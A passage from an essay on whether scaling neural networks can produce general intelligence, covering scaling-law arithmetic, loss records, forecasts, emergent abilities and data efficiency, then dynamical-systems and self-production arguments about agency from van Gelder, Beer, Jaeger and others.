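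The argument depends on what it takes to predict text. A model first learns easy regularities such as common words, spelling and grammar. Its remaining errors are then mostly in places where grammar doesn't help. If an invoice lists seven chairs at £46 each, predicting the number after "Total" requires multiplication. Branwen argues that the last small reductions in error are the hardest to get and the most valuable, since they require something like reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, held a similar view six years later. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

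Better prediction might not bring better reasoning, though. A sceptic's essay from the GPT-3 period, *larger language models may disappoint you*, forecast that bigger models would more easily write text that sounds like abstract reasoning but stay weak at the reasoning itself compared with their other skills. That forecast has failed in mathematics, but the models that disproved it combined more text prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and long chains of thought. Most people who now think scaling is enough mean scaling this combination.

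### Brains as direct fits

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct Fit to Nature* that interpolation does not rule out general intelligence, because brains interpolate too. They contrast ideal fits with direct fits. The ideal fit that a scientist looks for is a short rule with few parameters, like the kernel that recovered x² exactly and gave 9 at x = 3. A direct fit uses a great many parameters and dense samples, without an explicit rule. It works inside the region that the samples cover but can fail badly outside it.

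On their account, evolution is a blind process that fits organisms to their surroundings, and the brain learns in much the same way. It has an enormous number of connections, which it adjusts to fit a constant stream of experience. If that experience is wide enough, nearly everything the animal meets later falls between things it has already met. Human face recognition works like this, in that people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they have seldom seen, even though all faces share the same basic geometry.

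Hasson and colleagues, like Chollet, mean interpolation along a learned surface, so their argument does address his. To answer it, a critic has to name something people do that interpolation can't. Chollet would name exact, step-by-step reasoning. *Direct Fit to Nature* is much less helpful there. It treats deliberate thought as resting on directly fitted perception and action, and leaves open how thought gets from there to ideas that nobody has had before.

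### Why an exact fit can still predict well

Statisticians long had a different worry about large networks. A model flexible enough to pass through every training example will also fit the noise in the data, so its predictions should get worse. To see when this happens, suppose the true rule is y = x, and there are two slightly wrong measurements, 1.1 at x = 1 and 1.0 at x = 1.1. The right answer at x = 2 is 2.

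| Model | Fits both measurements exactly? | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight: y = wx | No | 1.99 |
| Two weights: a line with any slope and height | Yes | 0.10 |
| Four weights: the same line plus a spike at each measurement | Yes | 1.45 |

The two-weight model can fit both points in only one way, with a line that slopes downward. In the four-weight model, each extra feature is a spike of height 0.5 at one measurement and zero everywhere else. Infinitely many combinations of weights now fit the data exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In that solution, the spikes fit part of the noise and the line slopes upward again.

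Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. They increased the size of several kinds of model, including small neural networks, and found that error on new examples peaked near the size at which a model could just fit its training set. Beyond that size, error fell again, often below its earlier minimum. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran and colleagues, 2019) reported the same curve in larger networks. It also reported that near the peak, more training data could make a network of fixed size worse.

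Double descent removed one reason to expect large networks to fail. But the test examples in these experiments come from the same source as the training data, so the result doesn't apply to inputs far from that data. It also matters less for language models, which usually train on too much text to fit it exactly.

### The scaling law in numbers

A language model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each next word, averaged over a long text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". A probability of 0.2 gives a value of 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

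Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, α at 0.34, B at 410.7 and β at 0.28.

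DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a higher loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. Training the two models took roughly equal amounts of computation, and Chinchilla also did better in practice.

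Multiplying both Chinchilla's parameters and its training tokens by ten would take a hundred times the computation and lower the loss to 1.81. The part of the loss above E would halve, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase in computation would roughly halve it again, so the loss would keep falling, but each equal reduction would take more computation than the last.

Transformers trained on images and on mathematics problems follow the same kind of curve as language models, according to *the scaling inconsistency*, a commentary on OpenAI's early scaling research. The curve's constants, however, depend on the training recipe and dataset. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a new recipe that matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic tested the recipe at four levels of computation,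 each about ten times the last, and the loss on unseen research papers fell from 0.527 bits per byte to 0.463, 0.407 and then 0.383.

Much of the improvement in training recipes may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a representative model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained combinations of the two. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different datasets aren't comparable. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used less than a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's computation, so the ratio could be quite different at the frontier. If it holds there, it would support critics who think performance depends on how well the training examples cover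 the problem.

### What the exponent may be measuring

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes a reason for the power law. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, which a network with N parameters divides into about N patches.

1. The width of each patch shrinks as N^(−1/d), because the patches have to fill a d-dimensional space.
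2. Inside a patch, the network approximates the true function with a flat piece, so its error is proportional to the square of the width.
3. The squared-error loss is the square of that error, so it is proportional to the fourth power of the width, which is N^(−4/d).

The exponent α is therefore about 4/d, so an α of 0.34 would mean a surface of about 12 dimensions. Halving the width of the patches on such a surface requires 2¹², or 4,096, times as many parameters, and reduces the loss by a factor of 16. On a two-dimensional surface, it would require only four times as many. Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training small networks to imitate other networks, which let them set the dimension themselves. The exponents were close to the prediction, though the match was looser for language models.

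This derivation is a quantitative version of Chollet's account of deep learning. Anyone who cites it to explain why scaling works has accepted that the network interpolates along the surface. The derivation also gives them a reason to expect steady improvement everywhere on the surface, but it gives no rate of improvement for inputs off the surface.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) derives the same curve from quite different assumptions. It supposes that knowledge comes in separate skills, which a network learns in order of how often the data require them. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), a network that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^−α. Each skill could be an exact rule, so a straight line on a scaling plot doesn't show whether a network is refining an approximation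 or learning more algorithms.

### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders had little data on the leading models until November 22, 2026, when Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but has not yet undergone reinforcement learning. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) that an unreleased model has reached 0.732. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the unreleased model gives it 48%.

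Most of the fall in loss is recent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under Hoffmann's formula, if computation grows by the same factor each year, the loss should fall by slightly less each year. Steady growth in computation therefore can't explain the acceleration, and something else must have changed, such as the training recipe, the data or the rate at which OpenAI added computation.

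The speed-up may only reflect OpenAI catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once in a model from about March 2026, which is where METR's line bends. If so, the slow period exaggerates the speed-up that followed. Across the whole record, from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, the loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times METR's slow rate and well under half its fast one. The measurements are also uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison.

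The flat stretch is a problem for the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis. By the same blog's reading of the graph, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

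Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress does not come from pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. So about half the progress in that group came from something other than better text prediction. Nobody knows whether the share is similar for closed models.

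There is also a mismatch in the other direction, because the loss data bend sharply in 2026 while two broad capability indices do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026). Pachocki's measure leaves out that gain, because a chain of thought does not lower a base model's loss.

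Reinforcement learning is still gradient descent on a neural network, so those who think scaling is enough can reasonably count it as the same method. Chollet can equally say that long reasoning at inference time is the kind of addition he asked for. The loss record can't settle this disagreement, because it shows that OpenAI's models have kept getting better at predicting code like the code they train on, and an interpolator with denser training data would improve at that too.

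### How the forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that they were mostly too low. If deep learning were near its limits, forecasts that extended the trend should have been too high.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
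| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task a model completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

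Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI researchers did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, whose early experiments on copying binary numbers anticipated the kernel critics, had called an optimistic forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy" in July 2025.

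Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed benchmark scores would rise in a straight line. When ability grows steadily, an early rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

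Progress did fall short of the boldest scenario, AI 2027, which was published in 2025 and described a very rapid path to superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was about 65% as fast, and a July update raised that to about 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far.

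This record is strong evidence against the prediction that benchmark scores would stall. It is weaker evidence against the interpolation argument, which is about the kinds of problems a network can solve and doesn't include a timeline for failure. Developers train models heavily on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, and denser training coverage of those tasks would raise scores quickly even if the models only interpolate. The open problem in mathematics is different, because its answer was not in anyone's training data.

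### Emergent capabilities

Scaling laws describe average loss, which falls smoothly with scale, but particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. For example, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic such as three-digit addition, and the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

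Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. If a task has ten steps and one slip spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
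| 0.99 | 90% |

If a task has many steps and earns credit only when all of them are right, a model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.99 will look useless for a long time and then suddenly competent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose gradually instead of jumping. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, by scoring them more harshly.

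The reply explains the jumps, but they still matter because people usually want the whole task done. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can finish at a given accuracy per step. At 0.9 per step, it has an even chance of getting through about 7 steps. At 0.99 the figure is 69, and at 0.999 it is 693. A gain of less than one percentage point can therefore multiply the useful length of a task by ten. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, links the suddenness of recent progress to error rates per step falling until the tools became reliable enough to use. Real tasks can be harder or easier than the calculation suggests. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, but an agent that checks its work can correct some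 of them.

But the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models many times from different random starting weights. On some tasks, the runs split into those that learned the skill and those that didn't, and larger models succeeded in a larger share of runs. The pattern appeared even when they measured performance with a smooth loss. A researcher who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a leap even though the odds of success rose gradually. The result resembles that of Courtois and colleagues, whose odd-and-even network learned an exact rule or missed it depending on details of its design.

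The choice of test also affects whether progress looks sudden at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, built from a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, followed one straight line throughout. Specific skills are even harder to predict. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but has no formula for predicting which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

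None of this is evidence against the interpolation critique by itself. Suppose a network estimates each digit of a sum from similar sums in its training data. As the data covers more sums, accuracy per digit rises gradually and accuracy on whole sums jumps, even though the network has learned no rule for addition. A smooth curve doesn't prove the critique right either, because a network might learn an exact procedure bit by bit. Interpolation and an exact procedure differ in how accuracy changes as problems get further from the training data. A network that has learned to carry digits should add twenty-digit numbers about as accurately per digit as five-digit ones, even if it was trained only on numbers of up to five digits. A network that interpolates should become less accurate per digit as the sums grow longer. Emergence would be evidence against the critique if the jump came with sustained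 accuracy far from the training data, or with a visible change in how the network computes its answers. Such a change occurs in grokking, where a small network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training set.

### The amount of data

The main objection to the scaling view is how much text language models need. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) puts a child's exposure to language at less than 100 million words by age 13, or around 130 million tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as many, and later models have trained on far more. Needing this much text counts heavily against these models under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides skill by the experience used to acquire it.

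Larger networks learn more from each token, but by Hoffmann's formula, adding parameters alone will not let a model learn from as little data as a child does. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters would need about 580 billion tokens to reach the same loss as Chinchilla, and one with unlimited parameters would still need about 320 billion, over 2,000 times the child's share. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula's constants, which lowers the last figure to about 190 billion, still more than a thousand times the child's share. Closing the gap would take a better recipe or better data, and the gains that Patel and Han and Magic report are still small compared with it.

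The usual reply is that the comparison is unfair because a child does not start from random weights. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain, and Hasson and colleagues regard that as part of the fitting. But the human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. So evolution can have passed on a layout, some drives and a good way of learning, but not the trained weights. Others point out that children also take in an enormous amount through their eyes. Yet children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so sight can't account for most of the difference in language.

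A better reply is that training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so efficiency should be judged by how fast the trained model learns something new. Branwen earlier emphasized GPT-3's ability to learn a task from its prompt, and GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is a stronger example. The model keeps what it learns in those games only as long as its harness stores it. Even so, a system can learn quickly after very inefficient training.

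Whether the waste matters depends on the supply of examples. If general intelligence is defined only by ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, a developer with enough data loses nothing by using it. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own practice problems and a program can check the answers, so the supply is close to unlimited. In fields where examples are rare and feedback takes years, a developer can't collect or generate enough data, so a learner that needs a thousand times more of it than a person does is at a disadvantage.

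## The case that agency requires recurrent or self-maintaining dynamics

More data and computation will not produce an agent if agency depends on how a system works rather than how much it has learned. Critics who take this view make two claims. The first is that cognition is a process in time, in which a brain, a body and their surroundings continuously affect one another, so a device that takes an input and returns an answer omits most of that process. The second is that only a system that produces and maintains itself can have goals of its own. These claims often appear together but set very different requirements. A steam engine's governor meets the first requirement without producing any part of itself, and an engineer could try to meet it in a neural network by adding recurrent connections. The second requirement rules out nearly everything engineers build.

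### The steam governor

James Watt adapted a device from windmills to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. The flywheel turns an upright spindle that has two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on its end. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outward, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the wheel. When the wheel slows, the arms drop, the valve opens and the speed recovers.

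In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed Watt's governor as a reference point for models of cognition. The philosopher William Bechtel explained in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that van Gelder contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that works in steps. This device measures the wheel's speed and compares it with the target. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. In Watt's governor, the wheel, the arms and the valve all move at once, and each affects the others.

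A little physics shows how closely they depend on one another. If the spindle turns steadily at ω radians per second, arms of length l (in metres) settle at an angle A from the vertical, where

cos A = 9.8/(l × ω²)

Half-metre arms settle at about 39 degrees when the spindle makes 48 turns a minute, and at about 57 degrees at 57 turns a minute. But they take time to settle, and the valve moves with them as they do, which changes the speed of the wheel. The angle of the arms and the speed of the wheel therefore each depend on the other's recent history.

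In a 1998 article, van Gelder split the general proposal into a hypothesis about what cognitive agents are (dynamical systems) and a hypothesis about how to understand them (with the mathematics of such systems). The hypothesis about what agents are excludes very little, because a laptop running a chess program also has a state and a rule for how it changes. The hypothesis about understanding has more content, since it implies that attractors and feedback will explain behaviour better than stored symbols and rules. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, replied that a full account of cognition will need both kinds of theory. In her view, the important problem is how structures that process information can emerge in a complex dynamical system. The research notes *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* call the supposed opposition between dynamics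 and computation "deeply misguided".

### An agent that catches circles

The governor only regulates an engine. For something closer to cognition, Randall Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a simulated agent in 2003 that slides left and right while objects fall toward it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its controller is a continuous-time recurrent network, in which the state sᵢ of each neuron changes according to

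τᵢ × dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here Iᵢ is the neuron's input from outside and wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gⱼ and θⱼ set its steepness and position. The time constant τᵢ determines how slowly the neuron responds.

The state of a neuron with no connections drifts toward its input. If the input jumps from 0 to 1, the state covers about 63% of the distance in time τ, so it lags behind any changing input. A neuron that excites itself can hold a memory. With a self-connection of 10, a θ of −5 and a g of 1, it has two attractors at about 0.07 and 9.93 when there is no input. A strong enough pulse of input pushes the state from the lower attractor past 5. The state then rises to the upper attractor and stays there after the pulse ends.

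Beer's agent has seven distance sensors spread over a 30-degree field of view. Seven sensory neurons feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons that pull in opposite directions. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient descent. The algorithm varied the connections, time constants and other values, and favoured agents that ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. Half of the 14 runs produced agents that scored above 90%. The best agent scored 97% on 10,000 random trials.

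This agent moves under the falling object, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. Under a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops. Under a diamond, it pauses at the second turn and then moves away. It tells the two shapes apart mainly by width, since the circles are 30 units across and the diamonds about 42.

To explain the sweeps, Beer calculated what the agent would do if the object hung still at each point in its field of view. With a constant input, the network always settles at an attractor, and each attractor gives the agent a fixed sideways velocity. At some positions that velocity carries the agent toward the object, at others away from it, and in a central region it is zero. In the task itself, the object keeps falling, so the attractor keeps changing, and the network's state follows it without catching up. The agent therefore overshoots the object, turns back and overshoots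 again. With a circle, it eventually enters the central region too slowly to leave and stops there. A diamond is wider, which enlarges the regions that drive the agent away, so it moves off before it can settle. The agent needs the lag to tell the shapes apart, and it became much worse at doing so when Beer shortened the time constants of the middle neurons.

If this explanation is right, the agent should also wrongly catch some diamonds that are much wider than any it met during evolution. Beer predicted two more ranges of width where this would happen, and tests found both, one from about 48 to 55 units and the other starting at about 59.

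He found no neuron, or combination of neurons, whose activity stood for "circle" or for width, and no single moment when the agent decided. When he swapped a falling circle for a diamond, whether the agent still caught the object depended on the exact time of the swap, and the agent's commitment fluctuated until late in the fall.

Beer built the agent to illustrate a style of explanation, not to show that a feedforward network would fail. He notes that the shapes would be hard to tell apart from a single early snapshot from the seven sensors. A feedforward network that received several snapshots at once might distinguish them.

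### Representation and things that are absent

Van Gelder thought the governor showed that a system can control its behaviour without representing anything. Bechtel disagreed. He held that one thing represents another if it carries information about the other for some user. The arms carry information about the wheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses that information. The speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the information into a form that could.

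Van Gelder objected to this reading because the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. At other times the arms lag behind. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late or wrong and still be a representation. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as representation. Bechtel saw no conflict, because a thing can represent something that it also helps to change. His reading is convincing, though it requires so little of a representation that a thermometer on a boiler would count if a mechanism used it to adjust the flame.

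Van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port also allowed that the states and attractors of a dynamical system can represent things. They said the system's rules apply to numbers, while a computational system's rules apply to the representations themselves. A trained neural network also does arithmetic on numbers, so in this respect it is more like the governor than the step-by-step device. Van Gelder and Port did distinguish recurrent networks from feedforward ones, but they did so because recurrent networks have feedback.

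The dynamical approach has a harder time explaining behaviour that concerns absent things. A governor is always connected to its wheel and Beer's agent always has the object in view, but a person planning next year's holiday has no such contact with it. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called tasks of this kind "representation-hungry". Beer answers that internal state is enough for a system to act on what is absent. With state, an agent can respond to past events, start a sequence of actions without a trigger and prepare for something that has not happened yet. The self-exciting neuron responds to a past event on a tiny scale, by staying at its upper attractor after the pulse.

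But remembering a pulse is much simpler than proving a theorem about prime numbers, and Beer accepted that his task only begins to address the problem. Language models have advanced quickly in mathematics, which involves no object to track or body to steer. Their success counts against the idea that all intelligent behaviour needs continuous physical contact with its subject, but not against the narrower claim that catching, walking and handling objects depend on such contact.

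### Unrolling a loop into layers

Suppose a recurrent network computes new state = f(old state, new input). After three inputs, its state is

f(f(f(s₀, x₁), x₂), x₃)

where s₀ is the starting state. A feedforward network with three copies of f, one after another, does exactly the same calculation. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain that this works for any recurrent network that runs for a limited time in separate steps. Engineers call the procedure unrolling. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes that no task can be solved only with recurrence. So recurrence can't be a special ingredient that lets a network compute something that a large enough feedforward network could not.

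However, the feedforward version can be enormous. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1) × n new nodes. Beer's controller has 14 neurons, each with its own state. It works in continuous time, so an engineer would first have to divide time into short steps and accept a small error. Unrolling it for 500 steps would take 7,000 neurons. At ten steps a second, a day of activity would take about 12 million neurons and 60 million connections, compared with 70 connections in the original. The copies can share their weights, so unrolling adds no weights to learn, but hardware that builds every layer separately has to hold every copy.

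Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte reverse the usual view by treating feedforward networks as a special case of recurrent networks, those without loops. They point out that some recurrent networks that would fit in a brain or a phone would not fit once unrolled. A recurrent network can also spend more steps on harder problems. They describe a recurrent image classifier that stops when it is confident enough. By changing the required confidence, its designers could match the accuracy of several feedforward networks of different sizes with about the same computation on average. This is evidence that recurrence is flexible and compact, although it gave no higher accuracy for the same computation.

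Unrolling also fixes the number of steps in advance. A network unrolled for ten steps would need another layer to take an eleventh, while the recurrent original can run again. Its answer may still be wrong, because training doesn't guarantee that the network has learned a rule that keeps working. But it can attempt longer problems without a redesign. A single pass through a transformer is also limited to a fixed number of steps, because the number of layers is fixed.

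Unrolling also leaves the loop through the outside world in place. In Beer's task, the second input depends on how the agent moved after the first, so the unrolled network can't receive all its inputs at the start. Each layer has to produce a movement and wait for the result, and the network has to hold its activity somewhere in the meantime. That held activity is a state in the terms used here, so an unrolled controller in a changing environment is still part of a dynamical system. The proof removes the need for wiring that loops back on itself, but an agent can still need memory and feedback from its surroundings.

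### Systems that make themselves

Adding memory and feedback would not satisfy critics who think an agent must produce itself. Their model is the living cell, whose metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins fold into working shapes only in a fluid with the right chemistry. Pumps and channels in the cell's membrane maintain that chemistry by controlling what enters and leaves, and the cell builds the membrane, pumps and channels from the fats and proteins it makes. If any of these processes stops for long, the others fail too. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis.

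Organisational closure is a more exact version of the idea. In this theory, a constraint is anything that limits what a physical process can do, such as an enzyme that speeds up one reaction or a membrane that blocks a molecule. A system has closure when every constraint in it depends on another to be produced and helps produce at least one other. Such a system still needs a steady supply of energy and materials. A hurricane also sustains itself by using energy, but it lacks closure because it does not build a set of parts that build one another.

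Closure is a much stronger condition than recurrence. Activity in Beer's network feeds back into the network, but it never makes a neuron, a connection or the computer that runs the simulation. A language model in a loop takes its own output as input, but the loop doesn't make the chips or electricity the model runs on. Adding feedback to a neural network therefore brings it no closer to autopoiesis.

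### Jaeger's argument that algorithms only mimic agency

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Johannes Jaeger (2023) uses the idea of self-production to argue that present AI research is very unlikely to lead to general intelligence. Jaeger defines general intelligence more broadly than success on a test of human tasks. It includes reasoning, solving problems and learning, which Jaeger thinks a formal system can at least partly capture. It also includes common sense, coping with ambiguity, finding new ways to represent what one knows, and setting one's own goals, which is the subject of much of the argument.

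Jaeger holds that goals arise from self-maintenance. A cell has to keep working or it falls apart, so sugar is good for it and a toxin is bad for it regardless of what any observer thinks. Its most basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on existing. A program has nothing comparable at stake, because it can sit on a disk for years without doing anything to maintain itself, and a user can delete it and load a copy that works just as well.

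The next premise is that no formal procedure can fully determine what is relevant. Jaeger borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, such as chess, where the problem is fully specified, and large worlds, where information is scarce and often misleading and an organism first has to work out what its problem is. Doing this by algorithm leads to a regress. A program needs a defined set of options to search through, but defining that set requires identifying which features of the situation matter, which is another search problem that needs its own set of options. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues later made this the centre of the case in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), arguing that an organism must turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones before it can apply any rules of inference.

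The remaining premise is that people give present AI systems their goals. Developers choose the training objective and data, and build the hardware and the interfaces to the world. A language model's objective is very broad, but it still comes from outside the model. Jaeger concludes that these systems imitate agency without having it, and that larger models won't have it either, because agency depends on organisation, not size. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, Jaeger expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

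The premise about relevance is the weakest. Jaeger says that even a bacterium solves the problem of relevance, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. But selection produced those mechanisms over many generations, and the bacterium doesn't escape the regress by reasoning. If an inherited mechanism is enough, it is unclear why one produced by gradient descent would not be. Jaeger's best answer would be that food matters to the bacterium, whereas nothing matters to the network. That may be true, but it relies on the premise about self-maintenance, so the argument from relevance adds no independent reason to doubt that machines can be agents.

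### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental capacity depends on what a system's states do, not on what the system is made of. On this view, a machine has a goal if some state in it guides its choices, persists through setbacks and gives way when something more important comes up. Where that state came from does not matter. People are agents even though evolution gave them their strongest drives and parents and teachers gave them many of their aims. A functionalist would therefore accept Jaeger's observation that developers supply a model's goals, but deny that it shows anything about whether the model is an agent.

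In response, Jaeger mainly disputes the idea that every physical process is a computation. Alan Turing's theory described what a person can calculate by rote, and Jaeger argues that treating it as a theory of nature is a mistake. Scientists can simulate a process on a computer without the process itself being a computation. Jaeger grants that programs, including systems that rewrite their own rules, can reproduce much of a cell's circular organisation. But, citing the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others, Jaeger maintains that such a simulation must always be incomplete. The simulation also does not build the machine it runs on. In a real cell, the genetic code specifies the enzymes that read the code, so there is no boundary between software and hardware.

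This answer works against someone who thinks everything is a computation, but a functionalist doesn't have to think that. Simulating a calculation gives a real answer even though simulating a storm makes nobody wet, so the question is which of the two agency resembles. When a software agent books a flight, the passenger gets a real seat. Jaeger would say that the agent acted on the passenger's behalf and wanted nothing itself. The functionalist can agree that it wanted nothing and still say that choosing and carrying out the steps was agency in the behavioural sense. Further observation would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about everything the software did.

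*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats agency as several capacities that a system can have to different degrees, rather than giving it a single definition. A language-model agent might then score high on planning and zero on self-production. This makes such systems easier to describe, but Jaeger's claim that the capacities of a general intelligence depend on self-production would still need to be tested separately.

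### Mumford on working with people

In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician David Mumford (2026) agrees with the functionalists that silicon and brain tissue can carry out the same computation, an idea he takes from the vision scientist David Marr. But he thinks today's language models are missing a part. He uses "agency" to mean the power to act in the real world, which for an AI in a workplace means planning with other people and understanding what they want.

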